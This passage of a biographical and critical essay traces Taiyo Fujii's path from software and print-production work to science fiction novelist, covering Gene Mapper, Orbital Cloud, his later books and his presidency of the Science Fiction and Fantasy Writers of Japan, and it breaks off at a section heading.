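# Taiyo Fujii: from software developer to Japanese science fiction novelist

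## Early jobs and the self-publishing of Gene Mapper

Taiyo Fujii (藤井太洋, born 1971) is a Japanese science fiction novelist from Amami Ōshima, an island between Kyushu and Okinawa. He turned to fiction at about forty, after some fifteen years working in print production, graphics and software. In 2012 he wrote his first novel, *Gene Mapper*, and produced and sold it himself as an e-book, titled *Gene Mapper -core-*. Hayakawa Publishing, one of Japan's two specialist science fiction houses, issued a revised and expanded version, *Gene Mapper -full build-*, in 2013. The English translation is based on this version. Fujii's second novel, *Orbital Cloud*, won Japan's two main science fiction awards, and he later served as president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan.

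### Work before fiction

The best source for Fujii's working life is his own essay, "From Software Engineer to Author", in *Boldly, the Ebook Way* (2015), a booklet from Junko Kamata's e-book company, Voyager Japan. He lists stage design, desktop publishing (laying out printed pages on a personal computer), multimedia and web production, design, illustration and software engineering. VIZ, the American publisher of the English edition of *Gene Mapper*, gives a shorter list that includes exhibition graphics. The stage design is the vaguest item, with no theatre, employer or year given. It probably came before 1996, because it is first on Fujii's list and he dates his first regular job to that year.

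Fujii's 1996 job was as a desktop-publishing engineer at Vanfu, a platemaking company that prepared pages for the printing press. Few clients used computers yet, so a job often began with a handwritten manuscript, and he had to learn every step from there to the finished book. In 1999 Vanfu took on the display graphics for the Japan Air Self-Defense Force museum at Hamamatsu Air Base and gave him the project. He planned it, researched and wrote the text, arranged the photography, edited, designed, drew the illustrations and delivered the printed matter.

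In 2003 he wrote a guide to Shade, a 3D graphics program. The book helped him get a job at e-frontier, Shade's developer, where he stayed for nearly ten years. He worked on software and also wrote two more Shade books, the official user's guide, press releases and promotional copy for the web. E-frontier owned a publishing subsidiary, so he also saw the management side of the book trade. By 2011 he had done nearly every job involved in producing a book, though he had not yet published a story.

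The only support for the claim that Fujii graduated from International Christian University in Tokyo is The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry, *Fujii Taiyō*. The entry may well be right, but neither VIZ nor Voyager Japan mentions a university in its biography of him. In the English translation of his essay, Fujii calls Vanfu his first full-time job "out of college", but in the Japanese original, *電子本らしく、潔く*, he writes only that he first took employment there in 1996.

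Fujii's stated age at his debut also doesn't match his birth year. In "The Overseas Challenge", an essay in Voyager's 2016 booklet *The Age of E-Books for Real*, he writes that he was 43 when he made his literary debut. Someone born in 1971 turned 41 in 2012, when the e-book came out, and 43 in 2014, when *Orbital Cloud* came out. Either he was counting from the second novel or he miscounted.

### The usual ways in

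Japan's two dedicated science fiction publishers, Hayakawa and Tokyo Sogensha, find new writers mainly through contests for short stories and novels, Fujii said in the Gizmodo interview *Technology Will Save Our Future, According To Japanese SF Author Taiyo Fujii*. Chōhei Kambayashi, who went on to win eight Seiun Awards, began this way in 1979, with an honourable mention in Hayakawa's contest. A newer route opened in 2009, when the editor and translator Nozomi Omori launched *Nova*, a series of anthologies of original stories published by Kawade Shobo. Fujii said that "dozens" of writers had made their debut in it. On both routes, an editor or a jury chose the work before readers could buy it.

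The two main awards come later in a career. SFWJ gives the Nihon SF Taisho Award (also called the Japan SF Grand Prize in English) each year, so it is a prize from fellow professionals. Fans vote on the Seiun Award as members of the national science fiction convention.

### Drafting on the train

Fujii dates the idea for the novel to the summer of 2011, a few months after the earthquake and the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. (The Japanese text of the essay gives 2012, clearly a mistake, since he was looking for writing software by September 2011.) Offices were limiting their air conditioning to save power, and the press was full of alarming talk about radiation. He went to a seminar where a professor from KEK, Japan's high-energy physics laboratory, discussed radioactivity as something scientists had studied for more than a century. Fujii had no training in science or journalism,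 but he thought he might be able to convey in fiction what he had understood there.

Fujii chose genetically modified food as his subject. He told Gizmodo about a news report on an agricultural laboratory that used genetic engineering to identify the DNA it wanted, then bred the plants by conventional crossing and presented the result as organic. Fujii thought crossing was riskier because it can introduce mutations outside the target. He thought direct modification was better, provided one knows which genes to change.

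Fujii had a full-time job, so he wrote on his iPhone during his commute. This has become the best-known fact about the book, and Japan Book Bank, a catalogue of translation rights, still leads with it. Fewer people know how much he learned from writing software. After about 4,000 characters, he could no longer find his place in a single text file, so he looked for a better tool among English-language apps for novelists, such as Storyist and A Novel Idea. These divided a manuscript into short sections, each meant to stand on its own. Users also had to write a pitch before starting the story, a sales description that settled who, what, when, where, why and how. This startled Fujii, but he adopted the practice and still followed it in 2015.

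Fujii did not yet know anything about point of view or other writing techniques, and by his own account he designed the plot like a first-person shooter, a game seen through the eyes of one character. When he had three chapters, he showed them to a friend, who told him that a story told purely in the first person like this was a hard-boiled techno-thriller, and that he was writing in a tradition whether he knew it or not. Fujii then reread his favourite novels as a writer. A friend's advice also led him to turn his planned short story into a short novel. He finished the draft in March 2012, about six months after he began, at the equivalent of 200 standard manuscript pages.

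### Why a Japanese novel needed EPUB 3

Fujii knew how to make a paperback himself: he could lay out the pages, draw the cover, obtain an ISBN and find a small distributor. He decided against it because he wanted a method he could repeat, and he expected a print run to be a one-off. At the time, books by established professionals might sell a few hundred copies.

Japanese novels were also difficult to publish as e-books. They run in vertical columns from right to left, so the pages turn in the opposite direction from those of an English book. They also use ruby (small characters beside a kanji that show its pronunciation), emphasis dots, and Latin letters turned on their side. EPUB, the open file standard for e-books, is built much like a website, with text in a web markup language and style sheets that control its appearance. It did not support vertical text until a new version, EPUB 3,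 which Kamata dates to October 2011, a month after Fujii had started looking for a text editor. Readers then needed software that could display EPUB 3. Two years later, Voyager Japan (2013) was still warning publishers that a correctly made EPUB 3 file might display incorrectly.

Fujii started making the e-book before reading apps could display Japanese EPUB text vertically. He had been writing in the notation of Aozora Bunko, a free online library of Japanese literature, which marks emphasis and the ruby beside kanji in plain text and converts easily to web code. He knew from hobby programming that WebKit, the open-source engine inside Apple's Safari browser, could already set web text vertically. He used it to view his pages and wrote a packaging system in the Ruby programming language to build the e-book file on the fly. He told Gizmodo that no EPUB 3 reading system was out at the time.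 He was more exact in the essay, writing that Apple's iBooks could show Japanese EPUB text horizontally and that he had heard apps from Kobo and the bookseller Kinokuniya would soon show it vertically.

He spent about a month on the conversion program. He could have converted 200 pages by hand in a few hours, but he expected to correct the text many times outside work hours, and the program let him rebuild the whole book with a single command. After he turned professional, he still wrote in Aozora notation and converted the text for import into his publishers' page templates.

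### A designer of rice

The novel's hero does similar work. The publisher's description on *Gene Mapper*'s Apple Books page sets the story in 2037, when manufactured "distilled crops" have replaced most ordinary ones. Hayashida is a freelance "style sheet designer" who marks up the genes of crops and designs how they will look. His client Kurokawa, who plays the part of the Japanese salaryman, tells him that a logo he drew into a field of SR-06 rice in Cambodia has begun to break up. The cause might be a coding error, a failed update, or something worse. To investigate, Hayashida flies to Ho Chi Minh City at the invitation of a man called Kitamura, because the old Internet, closed down in 2014, is still running there. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the English edition, on the same page, the trouble is a blight called red rust, and Hayashida receives a DNA file far more complex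 than it should be.

Hayashida's work resembles web and print design fairly closely. A web designer marks up a text to show what each part is, such as a heading or a paragraph, and keeps the instructions for its appearance in a separate style sheet. Hayashida treats a rice plant the same way, with the genome as the document and the colour of the field as the layout. His client complains that the logo looks wrong, a complaint familiar to printers and web designers, and he first suspects the causes a programmer would. Fujii had supplied graphics to a museum, documented a graphics program and written markup every day on the train. It seems reasonable to see Hayashida's job as Fujii's own, moved to agriculture, though Fujii does not make the comparison in the essays.

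### From Kobo to Kindle

Fujii first planned to sell the book for ¥500 on his own website, taking card payments through Gumroad, a new American service. In June 2012 he also obtained a US taxpayer number by telephone and tested the American stores. Apple's store would not accept his Japanese file. Amazon's would accept a version in horizontal text, and he worked out how to do this from the advice of people selling books in Polish and other languages that Amazon did not support. In July the Japanese retailer Rakuten, which had bought the Canadian e-book company Kobo, opened a self-publishing service in Japan, and Fujii made that the centre of his plan.

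*Gene Mapper -core-* went on sale there on 25 July 2012. Fujii worried that favourable reviews from friends would look planted, so he marketed the book openly, the way his company would have marketed software, with a dedicated website, release notes and web advertising. It went straight onto Kobo's bestseller list alongside books by Philip K. Dick and Arthur C. Clarke. He put this down partly to luck, because the other books were digital editions of old titles and his was the only new one.

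Fujii was not the first Japanese writer to self-publish digitally, though he suspected at the time that he was. In Voyager Japan's 2013 booklet, the magazine writer Yasushi Furuta recalls publishing several e-books of his own from 2010 onwards, through Amazon, iPhone apps and a Japanese site called Puboo. Furuta's sales were modest, and Fujii stood out for selling many copies.

The book came out on Kobo three months before Amazon opened its Japanese Kindle Store at the end of October, though biographies that mention only Amazon may suggest that it debuted on Kindle. Accounts of its success on Kindle vary. VIZ calls it Amazon Japan's number one Kindle bestseller of the year. In the essay, Fujii claims only first place in the literary category for 2012, and the Japanese wording makes clear that he means copies sold. He told Gizmodo that he had submitted the book for Amazon's best Kindle book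 of the year and won in the fiction category. He is probably describing the same year-end list both times, and VIZ seems to have dropped the category. It is unclear whether Amazon ranked by sales alone or chose among entries, but the store had been open for only about two months by the end of 2012.

VIZ also says that Fujii published the novel serially, in a digital format he designed. According to Fujii, he released it all at once as an EPUB and designed only the software that made the file.

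The figure of more than 10,000 copies comes from The Japan Times, which gives no source, period or breakdown by shop. Fujii gives no total in the essays or the interview. The figure is believable for a book near the top of two stores' lists, but nothing else confirms it. At ¥500 a copy, it would mean over ¥5 million before the stores took their share.

### Hayakawa and the English edition

Hayakawa approached Fujii after the Kindle success and contracted him to rewrite the book. His responsibilities at e-frontier had grown sharply just as the novel became successful, and he resigned in March 2013 because the extra work had made him ill. He spent a month of his convalescence on *Gene Mapper -full build-*, which Hayakawa published that year in paperback and as an e-book. He then started *Orbital Cloud*, partly as rehabilitation, and planned to look for another regular job when he was well.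 About four months later, he noticed that for the first time in his working life he was sitting at the same desk and doing the same thing every day, and that he wanted to continue. The revised *Gene Mapper* was nominated for both the Nihon SF Taisho Award and the Seiun Award but won neither.

Fujii had wanted foreign readers from the start. Bobby Tung, a Taiwanese e-book publisher, helped him self-publish a Chinese edition, which found at least several hundred readers but ruled out a commercial Chinese edition of the longer version. He learned that an English translation would cost around ¥3 million, then found a cheaper translator, an Irishman who lived mainly off pharmaceutical work, loved Philip K. Dick and agreed to take half the fee in royalties. The draft arrived on time, but Fujii was ill by then and had nobody to promote the book abroad, so he shelved the translation.

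The Hayakawa edition drew interest from foreign publishers. Two of them doubted that American readers would still be excited by a plot that celebrated open-source software. Haikasoru, VIZ's imprint for Japanese fiction, went ahead with an English edition, translated by Jim Hubbert, and its editors asked for two changes. The names Kurokawa, Kitamura and Kaneda looked too similar in Roman letters, so Kitamura became Yagodoh. The editors also wanted a new epilogue because they thought a sequel was coming, and Fujii based it on a scene he had been saving for the opening of the next book. Big Sky Library's *Taiyo Fujii* page lists the English edition as 237 pages long and published on 16 June 2015.

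Fujii drew a lesson from the process, based on a distinction software developers make. Localization means translating menus and building a sales network in one country, while internationalization means designing the program from the beginning so that localization will be easy. He decided that a novelist could also internationalize a book, by choosing universal themes and leaving out quotations, named songs and other borrowed material. As evidence that this works, he pointed to reviews by American readers, who praised the same things as Japanese readers and complained of the same thin characters and flat dialogue.

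### "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act"

Fujii told Robyn Lupo in *Author Spotlight* that a short story from the same period began when his fingers remembered the old password of his web server. He started to imagine an ordinary computer engineer running one of his own programs again after decades. He set the story in the world of *Gene Mapper*, where a heavily policed network called TrueNet has replaced the Internet, so he only had to invent the drama. Its hero, Minami, feels as obsolete as the "zombie" programs still running on the abandoned Internet. That feeling also drew on Fujii's own experience of losing his identity on a Japanese social network when Twitter displaced it.

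The story first appeared in Japanese as "Collaboration" in *S-F Magazine*, in 2013 according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction but 2012 according to other bibliographies. Hubbert's translation ran in the American online magazine *Lightspeed* in July 2015. That August Fujii travelled to the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) in Spokane, Washington, and spent all his earnings from the English *Gene Mapper* on the trip. There he got to know the editor Neil Clarke, who took the story for his anthology *The Best Science Fiction of the Year*. As far as Fujii could tell, no Japanese writer had appeared in an English-language "best of" volume since Hiroe Suga in 2000.

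## Orbital Cloud and the books that followed

In 2014, Hayakawa published *Orbital Cloud*, which Fujii had begun during his convalescence. It is a thriller, set mostly in 2020, about a swarm of small spacecraft that could knock out every satellite around the Earth. Haikasoru published Timothy Silver's English translation on 21 March 2017.

### A friend's satellite tracker

In an interview with VIZ for the English edition, Fujii traced the novel to the International Space Apps Challenge, an annual event where NASA invites volunteers around the world to write software for space projects. He organized a team called "Our Sphere" to display satellite orbits in 3D in a web browser, and met hundreds of space fans from other countries. He decided to write a novel about them and Isana Kashiwai, the friend who had invited him.

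Kashiwai developed GoogleSatTrack, which plots satellites on Google Maps. Fujii had seen it at an early stage and was amazed to find it later on the screens of the Space Shuttle control centre. Fujii says Kashiwai made a small web application to feel closer to space, put it online, and made many other space fans happy.

Kashiwai is the model for Kazumi Kimura, the hero of *Orbital Cloud*, who runs a website called Meteor News that forecasts shooting stars. Kazumi can also work out orbits in his head, an ability Fujii does not attribute to his friend. Much of the equipment in the book is readily available. Lingen, in *Orbital Cloud, by Taiyo Fujii*, was pleased that the characters use large numbers of Raspberry Pis, the cheap single-board computers popular with hobbyists.

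### Moving a spacecraft without propellant

Fujii based the spacecraft in the novel on papers by the Japanese space agency, JAXA, about electrodynamic tethers. These are long conducting wires that move a satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. A satellite normally changes its orbit by firing a small rocket, and can't manoeuvre once the propellant runs out.

The wire's motion through the field at orbital speed creates a voltage between its ends. If the circuit can close through the thin, electrically charged gas at that height, a current flows and the magnetic field pushes the wire sideways. For a wire at right angles to the field, the force is *F = BIL*, where *B* is the strength of the field, *I* the current and *L* the length of the wire. One ampere in a kilometre of wire, in a field of 30 microteslas (typical of low orbit), gives 0.03 newtons, about the weight of a three-gram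 coin. This tiny force can continue for months.

In most low orbits, the current that flows naturally through the tether acts as a brake. The satellite sinks, and some of its orbital energy turns into electricity. Using a tether saves propellant, but to climb, the satellite needs solar panels or a battery to drive the current the other way and reverse the force.

Engineers had tested tethers in orbit well before Fujii wrote about them. In a review first published in *Interzone* in 2017, Lunan (2025) describes Space Shuttle tether experiments from 1992 and 1996. Both partly failed, which he blames on manufacturing problems rather than the idea itself. Many later tethers also failed, though some worked completely.

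In Fujii's version, each craft consists of two small devices joined by a fairly short tether and revolving around each other. Thousands of them move in clouds that Lunan compares to flocks of starlings. By the formula above, a short tether gives a weak push, but a light craft doesn't need much. The tether points the opposite way after each half-turn, so the pushes from a steady current would cancel out. To gain height, the craft would have to reverse the current in time with the spin.

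While Fujii was writing, someone from JAXA came to ask him for the secret of his tether. The visitor smiled at his explanation, but Fujii doesn't say whether the smile meant the tether would work. He told VIZ he still hoped to see JAXA's own tether project get going.

### The "Great Leap"

The plot begins with the spent second stage of an Iranian rocket, SAFIR 3, which is accelerating when it should not be. Kazumi notices this in his data and sees a story that would bring visitors to his site. Ozzy Cunningham, a wealthy amateur astronomer in the Seychelles, notices it too, names the object "the Rod from God" and posts pictures on his blog. The CIA and NORAD, the military command that tracks objects in orbit, start to treat it as a possible weapon.

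The rocket stage is a decoy, and a cloud of tethers is pushing it. Samovar (2017), a magazine of translated speculative fiction, gives the fullest account of the tethers' origin. Jamshed Jahanshah, an Iranian scientist, worked out the theory with pen, paper and a calculator. His thesis reached North Korea, where Ageha Shiraishi, a former JAXA engineer, used it to build the hardware. At JAXA, Shiraishi had been good at finding software bugs and had plenty of ideas, but the directors weren't interested. He now wants to clear the sky of everything the established space powers have put there, so that the countries they shut out can make a start. He calls the plan the "Great Leap For the Rest of the World".

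His method of attack suits this aim. Existing anti-satellite weapons shatter their targets at high speed. The fragments can hit other satellites and produce more fragments, a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome, which Fujii told Gizmodo was one of the novel's subjects. Orbits full of debris would be no use to North Korea or Iran either. Shiraishi's tethers converge on a satellite at low relative speed and punch holes in it, so that it stops working or tumbles out of orbit. The tethers disable all five of Japan's surveillance satellites, proving that the method works.

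Shiraishi also needs to divert the Americans' attention. In the novel, Western news agencies all use the same commercial program to translate the North Korean leader's speeches. Shiraishi's side corrupts it with code hidden in a cat-food advertisement, so that one of the leader's favourite phrases is translated into English as a hint at an orbital bombardment system. Everyone who reads the speeches in another language wonders why the West is so alarmed. This is probably the most characteristic invention in the book, because overlooked software nearly starts a war.

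Kazumi's main ally is Akari Numata, who turns out to be Shiraishi's niece and protégée. They join CIA and NORAD staff in a Seattle hotel room. Jahanshah is stunned to learn that someone has built his invention, and he helps them from Tehran. The billionaire Ronnie Smark and his daughter Judy, a journalist, are in orbit to try out his new space hotel, which the tethers could tear apart. Judy's blog posts from the hotel appear between the chapters set on the ground.

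Fujii takes Shiraishi's politics seriously. Sekiguchi, a Chinese spy who has been posing as a JAXA official, tells Shiraishi that the newcomers, with fewer resources and worse technology, will only produce poor imitations of what rich countries already have. He answers that he will give them better ideas, starting with the tether. Kazumi tries praise instead, calling the tether a dream come true and asking Shiraishi to come with him and show the world what he can do.

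The solution relies less on engineering than the rest of the book does. An F-15 fighter launches a 1980s anti-satellite missile, which the US Air Force is about to retire, at the supposed Rod from God. The electromagnetic pulse happens to disable the tethers. Lunan calls this a deus ex machina, though perhaps an unavoidable one after the tethers had looked unstoppable for so many chapters. He is also unconvinced by the coincidence that puts the villain's niece on the hero's team. He still finds the book gripping, and thinks it is closer to Michael Crichton than to Andy Weir's *The Martian* because its characters use machines to fight one another rather than nature.

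Other English-language reviewers also preferred the technology to the characters. Publishers Weekly's review of *Orbital Cloud* praises the tether as a clever idea but calls the characters implausible and the setting poorly realized. Samovar's reviewer, who claims to shiver at the word "calculus", enjoyed the book but wished for fuller characters, and generously concluded that human brains and what they invent were the real protagonists. American readers had made the same complaint about the characters in *Gene Mapper*, so the weakness seems to be Fujii's own rather than specific to one plot.

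### The awards for Orbital Cloud

*Orbital Cloud* won the 35th Nihon SF Taisho Award, for 2014, jointly with Satoshi Hase's *My Humanity*. One author biography lists it as the 36th, but that was the next year's prize, which went to Kōshū Tani and Hiroyuki Morioka. Other sources date Fujii's award to 2015, probably because SFWJ announces winners early the following year, as it did in February 2023 for the 2022 prize.

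*Orbital Cloud* then won the Seiun Award for best Japanese novel at the 46th awards in 2015, the same year Fujii became president of SFWJ. An author biography on the Future SF site credits him with the "Japanese Nebula Awards". *Seiun* means "nebula", but the name misleads English readers because the Seiun is a fan vote and so resembles the American Hugo. The Taisho is closer to the Nebula, which American writers award.

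The novel also took first place in *S-F Magazine*'s "Best SF of 2014", according to VIZ's *Orbital Cloud* page. Hayakawa publishes both the magazine and the novel. The company also does well at the Seiun Awards, and Jonathan Clements writes in the SF Encyclopedia's *Seiun Award* entry that a cynic might rename them the Hayakawa Awards. The Taisho, a professionals' prize also open to films and comics, is therefore the best evidence that the book impressed people beyond Hayakawa's regular readers.

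### From electronic money to just war

Fujii set his next novels on Earth and even closer to the present. *Underground Market*, which the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* ran online in 2013 and published as a book in 2015, is set only about five years in the future, when an economic stimulus package gives tax breaks to people who use electronic currencies. *Big Data Connect*, also from 2015, is a police novel. Its criminals use the data people leave online to choose, stalk and attack their victims, and the police use much the same methods to catch them.

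Hayakawa published the collection *A Fair War* in 2017. Its title story dates from 2015 and appeared in English the next year. The Japanese title, *Kōsei-teki sentō kihan*, is closer to "rules of fair combat", a subject Fujii returned to at greater length in *Man-Kind*.

*Hello, World!* (2018) is named after the words that a beginner's first computer program traditionally displays. The National Diet Library, Japan's national library, lists five linked titles in its contents, including "Destination: Singularity" and "Five-Colour Revolution". The book centres on an ad blocker that can also filter out government propaganda. In several countries, people use it to see the news without fake stories, spam and hidden advertising, and it becomes a political weapon with revolutionary effect. Fujii had written about a similar filter in "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act", where people wear augmented-reality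 contact lenses to get some peace from advertising.

The book won the 2019 Yoshikawa Eiji prize for new writers, a mainstream literary award that extended Fujii's reputation beyond science fiction. He was about 48 and had been publishing for seven years, but the prize is for writers early in their careers, regardless of age.

*Tokyo Nipper* (*Tōkyō no Ko*) ran in the magazine *Bungei Kadokawa* from March to December 2017 and became a book in 2019. It is set after the Tokyo Olympics, in a new town on the former Olympic site. A teenager who has "retired" from parkour, the sport of running and vaulting across city obstacles, buys a new identity on the black market and gets drawn into the search for a missing Vietnamese immigrant. Education there is a business, and a "scholarship" is in practice a contract for indentured labour. The book was nominated for the 2020 Seiun (Loo, 2020, *Shoji Kawamori,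 Kia Asamiya, Naoyuki Kato Nominated for Seiun Sci-Fi Awards*) but lost to the final part of Issui Ogawa's long series *Tenmei no Shirube*.

Fujii also used the Olympics in *One More Nuke*, a thriller he was writing as a serial when he spoke to Gizmodo in 2015. In it, terrorists attack Tokyo with an atomic bomb during the 2020 Games. The pandemic delayed the real Games until 2021, which shows the risk of setting fiction only a few years ahead. *Orbital Cloud* had the same problem. Lunan observed in 2017 that its events were still just possible if North Korea began launching the parts fairly soon.

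Fujii was also working on *Man-Kind* by 2015. He described it as military science fiction about a "firearm trigger operator" in a near future governed by just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when war is justified and how soldiers may fight it. *S-F Magazine* serialized the novel from August 2017 to August 2021, and it won the Seiun for best Japanese novel at the 53rd awards in August 2022. Loo (2022), in *Evangelion, Irina*, lists it as a serialized novel and as joint winner with Keisuke Makino's seven-volume *Irina: The Vampire Cosmonaut*. Some lists put the award under 2021, the year the serial ended. Seiun voters customarily wait for a serial to finish.

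None of these later novels has a complete English edition. A chapter of *Hello, World!* appeared in English in 2020, and several short stories have also appeared, including "Just Like Migratory Birds" in 2021. English-language criticism of Fujii therefore focuses mostly on his first two novels, which are also his most technical.

### The case for positive science fiction

When VIZ asked why he wrote positive science fiction while dystopias were so popular, Fujii answered that science had made people happy. He thinks today's world is the best there has ever been, with less violence and poverty, and expects engineers to keep improving it. He has promised to set his novels in as positive a future as he can.

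Part of his reasoning is personal. Fujii told Gizmodo that a teacher in junior high school frightened his class with a picture of a baby in a test tube. Thirty years later he and his wife had a son by in vitro fertilization. A scan showed that the baby was breech, so they chose a Caesarean section. The boy was fine, but his mother began to bleed from the womb, and the surgeon stopped the bleeding with what Fujii calls a magnetic stent. The family was home five days later. Fujii reckons that if he had been an adult in the early 1970s, he would have been childless, and that in the 1980s he would have been a widower as well.

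Fujii's example is a good one, though not every detail is right. Surgeons were performing Caesareans long before the 1970s, but he is right about in vitro fertilization, since the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978. The story also explains why the picture in the classroom stayed with him, because the thing that had scared him as a boy later allowed him to have a child. He accepts that technology can kill people, destroy jobs or just make people sad, and claims only that it does more good than harm.

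Fujii also argues that much classic science fiction follows the plot of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which someone, usually too young, too poor or too careless, takes hold of a power too great for him and loses control of it. He objects that real engineering seldom goes like this. Things do go wrong even when engineers are on the job, but engineers and scientists also work hard to stop many problems before they become critical. People who despaired of the world would not bother, so he thinks a true hero is someone who wants the future to be better than the past.

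Fujii's argument has some merit. Prevented accidents make no news and poor stories, so journalism and fiction both portray technology too darkly. But he cannot show from this how often prevention works, and it failed at Fukushima. His argument also deals only with accidents, while Shiraishi in *Orbital Cloud* is an experienced engineer who knows exactly what his machines will do and wants them to do it. A skilled, hard-working enemy is the difficult case for the idea that skill and hard work keep technology safe, and Fujii put one at the centre of his best-known book. He responds by setting other engineers against Shiraishi, with some help from an old missile.

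Clements, who also wrote The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Fujii, sees him as a darker writer. He finds in the books a "cynical application" of the conventions of cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about computer networks and the people on their margins. He compares Fujii with Neal Stephenson and the Chinese novelist Ma Boyong. Clements sees Fujii's heroes as technicians and janitors who clean up after the digital revolution, shutting down "zombie" programs and dealing with old code that lies about like hazardous waste. He acknowledges the good that Fujii sees in networks, such as communication and education, but sets it against accidents and deliberate attacks.

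The two accounts are closer than they look, because Clements's janitors and Fujii's heroic engineers are the same people. In *Gene Mapper* a freelancer has to find out why the rice is failing, and in *Orbital Cloud* the owner of a small website has to find out why a dead rocket is speeding up. Clements focuses on the mess, while Fujii focuses on the competence of the people who deal with it. Gizmodo's interviewer sided with Fujii on *Gene Mapper*, which he found far more optimistic than Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl*, a novel with a similar subject and South-East Asian setting.

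"Cynical" suits some of the later books better. In *Big Data Connect*, the police use more surveillance to protect people from surveillance, and in *Tokyo Nipper* the trouble comes from employers and schools, which engineers can't fix. But *Hello, World!* centers on a small program that does more good than its makers expected, much like the satellite tracker Kashiwai built for fun. Fujii's plans in 2017 were hopeful too. He told VIZ he was going to write a novel set in the counterweight at the far end of a space elevator, where humanity would hear from another intelligence. He admitted the elevator might never work as an engineering project, but he wanted to see the plans. He also hoped his son would be able to go to Mars.

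## President of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan

Fujii became president of SFWJ in 2015, only three years after self-publishing his first book. Earlier presidents included Sakyo Komatsu, author of the bestselling disaster novel *Japan Sinks*, and Chōhei Kambayashi, who had entered the field through Hayakawa's contest. Before Fujii took over, the organization had nearly lost its prize, and a number of members had then left in a dispute over whom it would admit. It became a legal corporation in August 2017, during his presidency.

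The fullest English account of these years is Eli K. P. William's *A Science Fiction Rejuvenation in the New Era*, the second half of a history he wrote for nippon.com on SFWJ's sixtieth anniversary in 2023. William, a Canadian novelist living in Japan, belongs to SFWJ and has translated Fujii's work. He writes that Fujii "came to the rescue". He spoke to Fujii and several other members, but he quotes only one of the people who resigned, from a tweet.

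### A social club with a national prize

Eleven writers, translators, critics and editors founded SFWJ in March 1963 at a Taiwanese restaurant in Shinjuku, Tokyo. The first half of William's history, *Sixty Years of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan* (2023), dates the meeting to 5 March, though some lists give 3 March. Masami Fukushima, editor of *S-F Magazine*, was the leading figure, and the club's first office was at Hayakawa, the magazine's publisher. Fukushima's aims are known because someone taped the meeting. He wanted to distinguish professionals from amateurs and win recognition for a genre whose authors many people regarded as "abnormal".

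SFWJ kept people out to distinguish professionals from amateurs, and membership became a mark of prestige. A typical writer of the 1960s started in the fanzine *Uchūjin*, moved up to *S-F Magazine*, sold books to a publisher such as Hayakawa and then hoped to get into SFWJ. The editor Sanzō Kusaka, who joined in 1999, told William that joining was like a dream come true. The novelist Hirotaka Tobi, who has few friends and dislikes lively group conversation, saw joining as a formality.

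The club had no president for its first thirteen years, when Fukushima led it unofficially. The writer Shin'ichi Hoshi became its first president in 1976, so Fujii was only the 18th even though he took office more than fifty years after the club was founded.

SFWJ took on a public role in 1980 when it set up the Nihon SF Taisho Award. A jury of its members chose the winner each year, and both fiction and criticism were eligible. The rest of the club changed little. Takayuki Tatsumi, a scholar of American literature, compared SFWJ with other writers' groups in a fiftieth-anniversary history for *S-F Magazine*, which William summarizes. The Japan Writers Association offered health insurance and copyright management and looked after authors' graves, and the Mystery Writers of Japan had a safety net for its members. Besides the prize and its membership meetings, SFWJ offered parties and occasional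 trips to hot springs.

That was easier to accept while science fiction was selling well. Japanese publishers released 447 science fiction titles in 1985, typically in printings of 30,000, but sales then fell, and by the late 1990s many members were short of money. Mariko Ōhara, a cyberpunk novelist who in 1999 became the first woman to lead SFWJ, argued that it should become a corporation with a board of directors and give its members practical support. Her deputy, the critic Mari Kotani, remembers her as outspoken on the subject. Fujii, who carried out the idea, took office at least sixteen years after Ōhara argued for it.

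Although SFWJ did not become the corporation Ōhara wanted, it began to do more. It edited books to raise money and ran a prize for new writers from 1999 to 2009. In 2007 it helped to organize the World Science Fiction Convention in Yokohama, after the fans in charge ran into difficulties and asked for help. Some members still held to Fukushima's distinction between professionals and amateurs, and would have preferred to hold a separate professional convention nearby.

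### The sponsor leaves

The publisher Tokuma Shoten paid for the Taisho because its president, Yasuyoshi Tokuma, had made a personal arrangement with Komatsu. Tokuma died in 2000 and Komatsu in 2011. The next year the company decided that the informal pledge no longer held, and withdrew after 33 years as the main sponsor. Kusaka recalls that at one point the prize looked unlikely to survive.

Tsukasa Tōno, a novelist, became president in 2013 and set out to save the award. He formed a secret committee to redesign it for new sponsors, then wrote to companies and met their representatives. Dwango, a telecommunications and media company, agreed to take over as sponsor only weeks before the ceremony for the 34th award, so SFWJ did not have to skip a year. *Orbital Cloud* shared the next Taisho.

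Tōno completed the rescue before Fujii became president, without changing the club's legal status. But the episode showed how weak the old arrangement had been. For three decades the country's main professional science fiction prize had depended on an understanding between two men, and the club had no firm claim on the money after they died.

### How SFWJ could refuse a prize-winner

On 21 May 2014 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* ran an article on the troubles of Japanese science fiction that criticized SFWJ as insular. Its main example was Nozomi Ōmori, the editor of the *Nova* anthologies. SFWJ had just honoured him for *Nova*, then refused him membership. William calls the honour the 2013 Grand Prize, for the tenth volume, though lists of the award usually record a Special Award for the whole series.

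Under the club's original rules, a new member needed the whole assembly's consent, so one objector could keep anyone out. The novelist Fumio Takano, who has won several awards, told William that SFWJ turned her down several times in that period. She had apparently annoyed someone with very mild criticism of some members' work and of how the Taisho was run.

In 2005, SFWJ changed its rules so that a candidate needed either recommendations from three members or the Taisho, and then two-thirds of a membership vote. A single member could no longer veto a candidate, but more than a third of voters could still block one.

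Winning the prize therefore only put a candidate on the ballot. A small jury (five people in recent years) judged a body of work, and the whole membership then voted on whether to admit the person who had produced it. Members could disagree with the jury, or admire *Nova* and still not want Ōmori in the club. William does not give the vote count or the opponents' reasons, so it is unclear whether they had a serious objection to Ōmori or a personal grudge of the kind Takano suspected in her own case.

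Many members resigned in protest. The best known was the philosopher Hiroki Azuma, who wrote on Twitter that people who didn't want to contribute to the club's insularity should leave or not join. Azuma is the main shareholder in Genron, a science fiction writing school that employs Ōmori as a teacher.

Tobi thinks people put up with SFWJ's closed character because a private club is entitled to choose its members. But he points out that it also ran projects of public significance, above all the Taisho. He argues that such an organization needs procedures that people outside the genre can trust, including people who are hostile to it. This seems right even if the members had good grounds for rejecting Ōmori, because readers couldn't tell whether a group that voted on people by personal preference also awarded its prize that way.

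### What Fujii took from the Americans

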